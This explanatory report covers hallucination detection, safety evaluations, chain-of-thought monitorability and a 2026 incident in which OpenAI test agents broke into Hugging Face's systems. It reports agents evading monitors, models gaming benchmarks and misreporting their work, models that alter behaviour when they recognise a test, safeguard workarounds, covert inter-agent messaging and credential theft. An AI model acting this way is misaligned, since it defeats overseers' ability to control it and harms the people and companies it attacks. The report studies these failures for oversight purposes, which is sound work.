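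*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalises wrong answers. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which models answer from memory. A right answer gains a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining leaves the score unchanged. A model can therefore still raise its expected score by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%.

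The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not among all questions, so it measures what the model does when it doesn't know. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current version of the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. It declines or only partly answers the remaining 9%, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%.

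Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest, at 8%. A model that declined every question would score 0%, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy.

Models that know more are not reliably more cautious. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September and found that accuracy had risen to 67.2%, from 65.4% for Fable 5, but the hallucination rate had also risen, from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a result, the share of all questions answered wrongly rose from about 22% to about 24%, and the net score stayed the same. A week later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had improved on both measures. The hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and accuracy rose by 4 points. All these September figures come from the earlier version of the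 test, which was easier for most models.

These questions are hard and the models cannot look anything up, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a chatbot with a search tool is wrong in ordinary use. They do show that when the strongest available model lacks the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time.

How often a model hallucinates also depends on how a question is worded. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six models, including small open ones, about concepts that do not exist. They hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant, but only 16.2% when asked whether it existed. Individual models ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. Models that often declined to explain invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) measures this problem as an over-abstention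 rate, the share of answerable questions that a model declines. A hospital or law firm that chooses a model only for its low hallucination rate may get one that refuses a lot of useful work.

### Ways of catching an error

If a model won't decline, something else has to catch the error. There are five main methods.

| Method | Takes in | Puts out | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking against sources | The answer, and documents or records on its subject | For each claim: supported, contradicted or not found | Mistakes in the sources, and anything nobody wrote down |
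| Comparing repeated answers | Several answers to the same question | A score for how far their meanings differ | Errors the model makes every time |
| The model's own confidence | Word probabilities, or a percentage the model states | An estimated chance of being right | Confident errors |
| Signals inside the network | The network's internal activity while it writes | A warning score, sometimes before the answer is complete | Errors that leave no distinctive trace |
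| Human review | The answer and whatever evidence comes with it | Approval, correction or rejection | Whatever the reviewer lacks the knowledge, time or attention to find |

Checking an answer against sources is the most dependable method when a good source exists. A cheaper substitute is to have another model read the answer without looking anything up, but this can work very badly. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) used three small OpenAI models as judges of nearly 100,000 pieces of code containing invented elements, selected to be hard to spot. The judges missed 78% of these items on average. They did worst on invented software libraries, where 83.5% of the items fooled all three. A plausible library name looks the same whether or not the library exists, so reading more carefully doesn't help, but a program can look the name up in the public list of libraries almost instantly.

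Adding more judges didn't help much either. In the other categories, each judge was fooled about 75% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have been fooled on about 42% of the items (0.75³). They were all fooled on about 50%.

Comparing repeated answers needs no outside source. Researchers at the University of Oxford introduced a version called semantic entropy in 2023. The system puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, then

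$$SE = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

This simple version counts answers, while another weights them by the probability the model gave them. Ten answers with the same meaning score 0. If seven agree, two give a second answer and one gives a third, the score is about 1.16. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave score $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58, the maximum for three answers, so this method would have caught that error easily.

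Semantic entropy would have done worse on the letter count. All ten answers were wrong, but they fell into only two groups, so the score cannot be above 1, and it would be 0.47 if nine of the ten agreed. Because it measures whether a model is consistent, it detects invented facts well but systematic mistakes poorly. It also multiplies the computation needed by the number of repeats.

Reading a model's own confidence takes almost no effort. For base models it can be quite accurate. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training. Current products have all been through post-training, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes models as systematically overestimating their chance of being right. Even if a model were perfectly calibrated, one in ten of the answers it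 gave with 90% confidence would be wrong, and nothing would mark which one.

Signals inside the network are more promising in principle because they might give a warning before the model finishes its answer. As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, and researchers can train a small program to recognise patterns in them that tend to accompany errors. People who can use a model only through its developer's interface cannot see these states, so mostly only developers can use this method on the strongest closed models.

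### Warnings before the model commits

In *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Ruddell (2026) tried to measure how much advance warning such signals give. The paper introduces governability, the degree to which a model's errors on a given task can be detected before it commits to them and corrected once detected. A model commits when the direction of its answer is settled, which can be well before the last word.

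The study covered six models and twelve kinds of reasoning. Three were base models that could not follow the test instructions reliably, so Ruddell could look for warnings only in the other three. Two of those, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B, showed none. In the third, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, a warning appeared 57 tokens in advance.

That number comes from one run on one puzzle. The model has to take 8, double it, subtract 4, and multiply by the number of steps so far, which gives 12 × 3 = 36. Ruddell added a misleading definition of "step" that led the models to answer 48. Phi-3 committed to the wrong answer at token 94, after a jump at token 37 in a measure of how sharply its hidden states were changing. Mistral committed to the wrong answer at token 10, and the measure did not jump.

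On consumer hardware, a model takes one to two seconds to generate 57 tokens. That is too little notice for a person to step in, but Ruddell estimates that a program could block an agent's pending actions in about 0.05 seconds, or have a second model check the answer in about 0.5 seconds. On faster data-centre hardware, the notice falls to 0.3–0.6 seconds, so the second model might not finish its check in time.

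The warning was also less reliable when the model sampled its tokens. The first result came from a single run with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, and the detector raised a warning. Many products instead sample at random among the likely tokens. When Ruddell repeated the puzzle 50 times with sampling, the detector raised a warning in only 17 runs (34%). The model committed in 48 of the runs, and 31 of those had no warning. For this one puzzle, the result is compatible with a true detection rate between about 22% and 48%.

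The study is too small to support a general claim that two thirds of models fail silently. Its largest model has 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones. The repeated runs for Mistral used the base version, not the one that Ruddell had classified as silent. Ruddell has not published the formula for the signal and sells assessments based on it, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the work. The puzzle also contained a planted instruction that conflicted with the normal reading, so the signal may indicate conflicting instructions rather than error. Ordinary hallucinations involve no such conflict. When told that John is taller than Mary and Mary is taller than John, all three models tested answered that John was taller, but Ruddell does not report whether any signal preceded that answer.

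Mistral gave no warning that its answers were wrong, but it followed corrections when Ruddell supplied them. An operator could therefore fix its mistakes but wouldn't know when they needed correcting.

### Errors that reach a reviewer

The process around a model can also detect wrong answers. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, tested a system called Cognitive Core on appeals against a health insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. The system breaks each decision into steps, such as retrieving evidence, checking rules and challenging a draft conclusion. It then either lets the decision through, with 10% of such decisions sampled for checking, or holds it until a person approves. Seck compared it with two standard ways of prompting a model, ReAct and Plan-and-Solve, neither of which could send a decision to a reviewer.

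Seck counted no silent errors by Cognitive Core, five by ReAct and six by Plan-and-Solve. The test had only 11 cases, all from one field, and Seck chose them to expose the faults the system was meant to prevent. The totals also don't match the case-by-case results, which show two wrong decisions by Cognitive Core, six by ReAct and seven by Plan-and-Solve. The central result still holds, because Cognitive Core stopped both of its wrong decisions for review.

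It did so by stopping many of the 11 decisions, six according to Seck's text and seven according to the results table. If someone had picked seven cases at random for review, both errors would have been among them 38% of the time (7/11 × 6/10), so the result is only weak evidence that the system stops the right cases. The two rivals could not have scored well, because they had no reviewer and every error they made therefore counted as silent. By the same definition, having a person check every decision would have brought their silent errors to zero too.

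One of the rivals, Plan-and-Solve, wrote a long analysis that correctly found that a patient had not met the insurer's requirements, and then approved the treatment anyway. A reviewer could have spotted the contradiction by reading the analysis, but would have had no reason to doubt the decision if they saw only that.

Seck counts an error as caught once it reaches a person. This assumes that the person notices the error, which Seck did not test, and the assumption has a large effect on the result.

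### What happens to 10,000 answers

Suppose a company's model gives 10,000 answers a day and 5% are wrong. A detector catches 80% of the errors and falsely flags 10% of the correct answers. (These rates are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way for real ones.)

There are 500 wrong answers, of which the detector flags 400 and misses 100. It also flags 950 of the 9,500 correct answers, so reviewers receive 1,350 items. If they catch every error in front of them, 100 silent errors remain. If they miss a tenth of the 400, another 40 get through, making 140. In general, with $N$ answers, an error rate $e$, a detector that catches a share $d$ of errors, and reviewers who miss a share $m$ of the errors they see,

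$$\text{silent errors} = N e\,[\,1 - d(1-m)\,]$$

About 70% of the flags in this example are false alarms. Reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong may start approving items after a glance, and the number of silent errors then rises quickly.

| Case | Items to review | Real errors among them | Share of those that reviewers miss | Silent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,350 | 400 (30%) | 10% | 140 |
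| Reviewers stop trusting the flags | 1,350 | 400 (30%) | 50% | 300 |
| Detector catches 96%, falsely flags 30% | 3,330 | 480 (14%) | 10% | 68 |
| The same detector, with overloaded reviewers | 3,330 | 480 (14%) | 30% | 164 |
| Better model, 1% wrong, original detector | 1,070 | 80 (7%) | 10% | 28 |
| The same model, with bored reviewers | 1,070 | 80 (7%) | 50% | 60 |

The more sensitive detector halves silent errors only if reviewers stay just as careful while handling two and a half times as many items. If they miss more than a quarter of the errors they see, the company would have been better off with the original detector and more careful reviewers.

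A better model helps in every version, but it also makes it harder for reviewers to do their job well. With 1% of answers wrong, only about one flag in 13 marks a real error. A reviewer who trusts the model too much expects to find nothing, as does one who trusts the flags too little. Reviewers may also correct less when correcting takes effort, as in the experiment Bengio and colleagues cite.

Volume is the other constraint. At two minutes each, 1,350 reviews take 45 hours, or about a day's work for six people. If the company grows to a million answers a day, the detector will flag 135,000 of them, and reviewing them all would take more than 560 people. Six reviewers could check only 1% of them. If the company releases the rest unreviewed, the reviewers will stop only 360 of 50,000 errors, so the detector will be of little use even though it is as accurate as before. If the company holds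 the rest, fewer errors will get out, but more than 130,000 customers will have to wait, most of them for correct answers.

The company can do better by having its reviewers check the answers where errors matter most. It might release restaurant suggestions without review but hold anything that mentions a drug dose for review. This reduces harm without reducing the number of silent errors, which is a reason not to judge a system by that number alone.

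### When a hallucination is detectable

A hallucination can be caught in time when there is something reliable to check the answer against and the check finishes before anyone acts on it. An invented software library is easy to catch because a program can look up the name before the code runs. An invented court case in a legal brief is also easy to catch if someone looks it up before filing. In both cases, the model can have quite a high error rate without doing much harm.

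An error in a summary of an unrecorded phone call can go unnoticed because there is nothing to check the summary against. When a doctor reads a wrong drug dose off a screen in an emergency, the right dose is in standard reference books, but there is no time to look it up. An agent can turn the first problem into the second, because it may act on its own error within a second of making it. Holding irreversible actions until a check has finished fixes the lack of time, but it can't supply a missing source.

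Most hallucinations don't meet the break condition for undetectable errors, which requires that nobody able to act *could* have learned of the error in time. Someone could have looked up the court case. Usually nobody does, because there are too many answers to check or because the last thousand looked fine. More reviewers and better automatic lookups can fix much of that, but they do little for answers that have no independent record to check against. The remaining safeguard for those answers is to keep the model from acting alone on them.

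## Abilities and reasoning that tests before release can miss

A company can keep a model from acting alone on dangerous matters only if it knows what the model can do and how it tends to behave. Developers learn this mostly by testing the model before release. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. Those scores can mislead if an ability appears sooner than expected, or if the model recognises the test and behaves differently during it.

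### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scores

Language models usually improve as developers train larger ones on more text. Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which the improvement was not gradual in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of short sums, such as adding three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply. If hacking skill emerges in the same way, a test showing that today's model lacks it is little evidence that the next model will lack it too.

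Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the scoring. The sums earned a point only if every digit was right. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the same models improved smoothly with size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

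If a model gets each of a task's $n$ steps right with probability $p$, and one mistake ruins the result, then it completes the task with probability $p^n$.

| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 80% | 11% | practically 0 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

When a model's accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%, its chance of completing a ten-step task without error rises from 35% to 90%, and its chance on a hundred-step task rises from almost zero to more than a third. A tester who recorded only finished tasks would report a sudden new ability, though scoring each step would have shown it developing.

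This explains many of the jumps, but they can still do harm. An attack that fails at its last step usually does little damage, so someone defending a network cares about completed attacks, and those can quickly go from rare to routine. Scoring the steps also requires testers to know them in advance. And the formula treats every mistake as final. An agent that notices and fixes half of its mistakes raises its accuracy per step from 90% to 95%, and its success on ten steps from 35% to 60%, even if its first attempts are no better.

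Later work has made some predictions possible. According to its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI forecast the model's success on a set of coding problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. But the report also includes a task on which larger models did worse until GPT-4 did well. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would manage it without that training. In some cases this worked for models with up to four times as much training computation, which gives little warning because developers may scale up by more than that between generations. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues also found in 2024 that some jumps remain even under smooth scoring, so the scoring rule does not explain every jump.

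The most striking recent jump is in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had tested more than 30 leading systems by the end of 2025, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In December 2026 it reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that these two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. The conditions favoured the models, which had their safeguards off, faced no active defenders and, because of a setup error, started with extra access.

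Earlier tests had shown signs of this ability, although a success rate that goes from none to all looks emergent in the 2022 sense. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat a smaller, weakly defended AISI network. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all of its hacking tests. Anyone following these results could have predicted that some model would beat the hardest network, but it was much harder to predict which one, and a developer needs that prediction when deciding whether to release a particular model.

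In biology, each new Claude model helps expert teams somewhat more than the last, but the feasibility scores for their work have stayed at 3 out of 10 or below. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects that one day a model will overcome the remaining weaknesses all at once, and isn't convinced that Anthropic's method would reveal this beforehand.

### What people can read from a model

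Even a well-timed test helps only if people can tell what the model did and why. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

Actions are the most direct evidence because they do the harm, and a monitor can check them even when the model writes nothing else down. But a single command seldom shows its purpose, since copying a file could be a backup or a theft. In one AISI experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can reach) while a monitor checked only their actions. According to a Chinese news report on the experiment, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the most weakly protected sandbox without setting off an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less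 than 15% for earlier models.

AISI got the 45% figure by testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off and leaving out the 64% of runs in which the model refused. If those runs are counted, the model got out unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The newest model tested, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, got out unnoticed in 32% of its attempts, so newer models don't always do so more often. The monitor also caught nearly all the cases that required the most complicated actions.

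A chain of thought can show what a command is for before the command runs. It is informative because a model can do only a limited amount of computation between words, so on a hard enough problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading the chain of thought caught more misbehaviour in practical settings than watching actions alone, and that longer chains were typically easier to monitor. The paper concluded that the leading models were generally, but not perfectly, monitorable.

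A model's written chain of thought is not a full record of its computation. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere jointly warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that monitoring this text misses some misbehaviour, and that the text's usefulness for monitoring may be fragile.

Developers can also read the model's internal activity, meaning its hidden states. The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers take the hidden states $h$ from many examples with a known label, such as honest and dishonest answers, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

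$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

is close to 1 for one label and close to 0 for the other. A probe is cheap enough to run all the time, but it finds only the one thing its makers trained it to find. It may also have learned something that merely accompanies the label, such as the length or tone of the dishonest examples.

Some tools translate a model's internal activity into sentences. The newsletter article *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* describes the results of using one on Anthropic's models. In a blackmail scenario, the translation of Claude Opus 4.6's activity amounted to a suspicion that somebody had set up the situation to manipulate it, but its chain of thought showed no sign of this. Across the models, such unwritten suspicion appeared in 16% of safety tests and 26% of coding benchmarks, but in less than 1% of normal use.

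Translating a model's internal activity into text is useful because it can reveal things that no other reading would have found. The translation is hard to check because nobody has an independent record of what the activity means, and like any other text from a model, it can be fluent and wrong. Outsiders mostly have to trust the developer's account of the results.

In May 2026, AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a wider review of these methods by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, based on the literature and interviews with 25 experts. AISI's summary of the review, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, reports more than twenty ways oversight could weaken and concludes that newer methods are not yet mature enough to make up for the likely losses. The experts disagreed about whether watching and blocking actions would be enough to prevent harm, and about whether future models will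 reason entirely in their internal state, which would remove the chain of thought as a source of evidence.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some cases Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and decrypted the answers. A score from such a run doesn't measure how well the model searches. The consequences are worse in a safety test, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass and then behave differently in use.

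Two figures suggest how often Claude Mythos 5.2 considers whether it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it would misbehave) in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own figure, from its automated audit of the model's behaviour, is 43%.

The lower figure, 43%, is for a much more demanding measure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. The 43% is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, which means that the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. AISI counted every case in which the model considered the possibility that it was being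 tested, whether or not this affected anything. The two organisations also used different scenarios, so subtracting one percentage from the other would not show how often awareness had no effect.

Anthropic's measure has risen from 32% for Opus 5 to 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. But as cheema points out, the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. "Shaped a choice" could mean that the model behaved better than it otherwise would have, or that it pointed out the test and carried on as before.

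To see how much this could matter, suppose a model fails at a rate $f_s$ when it suspects a test and $f_u$ when it doesn't, and suspects one in a share $q$ of test runs. The tester observes

$$f_{\text{test}} = q f_s + (1-q) f_u$$

If a model suspects a test in 96% of test runs ($q$ = 96%), never fails in those runs and fails in 5% of the others, its failure rate in testing will be only 0.2%. In real use, where suspicion is rare, the rate would be close to 5%. If 1,000 test runs produce no failures, the usual calculation puts the failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But only 40 of those runs were free of suspicion, and 40 runs without a failure only put the failure rate without suspicion below about 7%.

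This is the worst case, in which runs where the model suspects a test provide no information about the rest. If the model behaves the same either way, all 1,000 runs count, however often it recognises a test. Anthropic asks for this consistency in the constitution it uses to train Claude. So the important question is whether recognising a test changes behaviour, and the evidence is mixed.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a mistaken idea of the test's purpose. An agent might assume that a test measures persistence and bypass a restriction that it would respect in ordinary work. Telling the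 agents only that they were in a test made no significant difference. Their success rate rose substantially when they were told the test's true purpose and fell substantially when they were told a false one.

These results are partly reassuring because the tests were making the models look worse than they were. But they also mean that a score can depend heavily on what the model infers the tester wants, and a model that infers this correctly could look better than it is.

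That may already have happened with Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in 34% of runs in an environment that tempts it to do so. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. Because the line also hints at what the benchmark measures, the result fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the supposed purpose of a test matters more than the bare fact that it is a test.

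On the researchers' wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, but a closer reading showed that it had misdescribed some of its solutions. It also exploited flaws in an ordinary coding task that nobody had built as a trap. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, the model had improved more at avoiding recognisable traps than at being honest.

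Developers can measure the effect directly by suppressing the model's internal representation of being in a test and running the same tests again, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. They can also watch the model in real work. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour came to light only during monitored use inside Anthropic, after a 24-hour review had cleared it for wider internal use. The institute concludes that developers should still test before release but rely mainly on gradual deployment and live monitoring. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after Claude models broke into real systems in ways that earlier audits had not foreseen.

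### Harder problems with less written reasoning

Relying on live monitoring assumes that monitors can still follow what a model is doing. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were poor at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, even when asked to. This was good news because a model that can't easily leave something out of its chain of thought is easier to monitor.

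By the autumn, there were signs that newer models were harder to monitor. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack, reports "a substantial decrease" from previous models in how well people can monitor its chain of thought. Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that such monitoring was a core part of the company's safety strategy and had no good substitute. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing hidden side tasks undetected. The company called this weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor.

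AISI measured the change with mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing out steps. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. GPT-6 Astra itself answers far faster than the student would.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reached a similar result with a broader set of tasks. It estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time without a chain of thought. The best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, though Astra solved so many of the tasks that anything from 8 minutes to an hour is possible. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had forecast that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 (their median prediction) and reach about 30 minutes by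 the end of the decade. Astra's estimated range already included 30 minutes in 2026. The ability to reason without writing the steps down therefore arrived years earlier than a careful forecast predicted, and it makes other abilities harder to detect.

AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had trouble doing it consistently over tens of thousands of words. The models were explicitly told to do this, and the study provides no data on how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

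OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for the causes. The study tracks how well models solve problems without a chain of thought, and how well they can control the content of one. The first ability improves as a model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

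where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th piece of a text with $N$ pieces. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Some changes to a network's architecture also improve unwritten reasoning. Control over the chain of thought can increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers or actions, and with training on text that other models generated.

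These findings are worrying because developers already do all of this to make models better. Lower perplexity is a basic aim of pretraining, so more capable models will tend to need less written reasoning unless developers deliberately prevent it. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability but expects chains of thought to become less useful to monitors as models grow more intelligent. AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than the institute anticipated. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that AISI sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself.

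### What monitors still catch

Monitoring still catches some failures. AISI's May review found that existing methods largely work well on today's systems, and in December the institute still considered monitoring useful. Anthropic's monitors caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks inside the company, and in very rare cases starting other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases together made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions the monitors reviewed. The monitors found no overtly malicious actions or long-running deception.

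Longer operations are also easier to monitor. An operation that would take a skilled person several days probably needs far more reasoning than a model can do without writing it down, and the longer the written reasoning gets, the harder it is for the model to keep something out of it. Complicated actions are easier to catch too. At the moment, monitors are therefore most likely to miss short, simple misbehaviour, such as an agent deleting a company's database with a single command. They are more likely to catch a long campaign to escape human control.

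Anthropic's low count includes only what the monitors noticed. A better-behaved model would set off fewer alerts, but so would a model that was harder to read, or one whose retraining had removed the visible signs of a fault without fixing it. Other measurements could distinguish these cases.

The most direct way to test whether the chain of thought still helps a monitor is to plant known misbehaviour in realistic runs and record what share the monitor catches with and without it, at a fixed rate of false alarms. If the share were no higher with the chain of thought, the chain of thought would no longer be informative. If the share were also close to the false-alarm rate, the monitor would be doing no better than flagging runs at random. Developers can also compare the longest problems a model solves without writing out its reasoning with how much reasoning a harmful operation would take.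 A limit of 40 minutes is still far below an operation lasting several days, but the previous limit was 6 minutes.

Planted cases may not resemble real ones, so it also helps to run two independent checks on real use. Suppose a monitor finds 40 bad runs in a month, a separate review of the same logs finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The monitor caught 20 of the review's 30 cases, or two thirds. If the checks really are independent, it probably caught about two thirds of all bad runs, which makes the total about 60. Together the checks found 50, so both missed about 10. Both estimates would be too low if the checks tend to miss the same cases, as two language models with similar training easily could. If the monitor caught a steadily smaller share of the review's cases, that would be strong evidence that it was failing, even if its number of alerts looked reassuring.

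OpenAI has begun to directly track the gap between tests and real use. But AISI warns that developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so some oversight could be lost without anyone noticing.

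## How long real failures by AI agents went unnoticed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that agents they were testing had attacked real people or companies. Their reports give enough dates to calculate the detection lag, the time between a failure and its discovery by someone able to act. The lags ranged from a couple of days to about seven months, mostly because nobody was looking, and concealment by the agents explains little of the delay. In the most serious case, people did look, understood much of what they saw, and let the tests continue.

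### From a stray note to an intrusion

Between July 11 and July 13, agents from OpenAI's internal tests broke into the live systems that serve users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report gives the most detailed chronology, with times in UTC.

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must use a known weakness in software to reach a secret string, called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work and relied on isolation instead. The agents had no direct internet access and no approved way to contact one another, but they could all install software from the same internal package store.

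The problems began during training, two months before the intrusion. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package store asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, and the store became a message board. By May 26, agents had also used the store to reach the internet. Around that date, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access, but agents kept doing both.

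On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the store. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside OpenAI's research network. The staff who investigated traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

Late on July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded the store and took it down. While restoring it, staff found an unauthorised account and other signs of a takeover. They took the store offline on July 5, cancelled the agents' credentials, and had a clean copy running early on July 6 with the known weakness blocked. The people who handled the June 27 alert had seen the message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it or what it meant. Security tests resumed on July 7.

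At 00:06 on July 8, agents were back on the internet through a different weakness in the same product. By that afternoon they had a new message board. On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them with the others. At 04:38 on July 11, an agent got private data from a Hugging Face server for the first time, and at 16:07 an agent ran its own commands there. Within 13 hours, agents went from controlling one worker (a process that handles datasets) to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. In all, they ran code on 41 workers and copied four private code repositories.

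Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. At 12:03 on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about odd activity in its research systems, caused by a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and taken control of an underlying machine.

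On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after a break-in at Hugging Face, and that its investigation had also turned up OpenAI's package store. OpenAI learned only then that its agents were probably the intruders. It put its first containment measures in place that day and disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

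### Noticing without acting

These dates can go straight into the time condition. Private data that has left a company can't be taken back, so the morning of July 11 is a reasonable deadline. Counting from the first note on May 12, the deadline fell on day 59.5. The June 27 alert came on day 46, so the condition was

$$46 + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{stop}} < 59.5 \text{ days}$$

OpenAI therefore had about 13 days to decide and act. On July 19 it stopped the runs five and a half hours after an alert. The same response on June 27 would have easily met the condition, as long as OpenAI didn't then restart the tests without fixing the fault in the agents. Instead, the total came to 68 days, more than a week too late.

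Detection worked well enough in June, but the responders misjudged what they saw. They had the alert, its source and even the message board. They seem to have treated the activity as a messy test, which is understandable, since scanning networks is roughly what agents in a hacking test do.

The May 26 observation is harder to classify. A team saw the behaviour more than six weeks before the intrusion, but it is unclear whether anyone on that team could have halted the training. If no one could, the observation does not meet the detection test, even though some of the company's employees knew about the behaviour.

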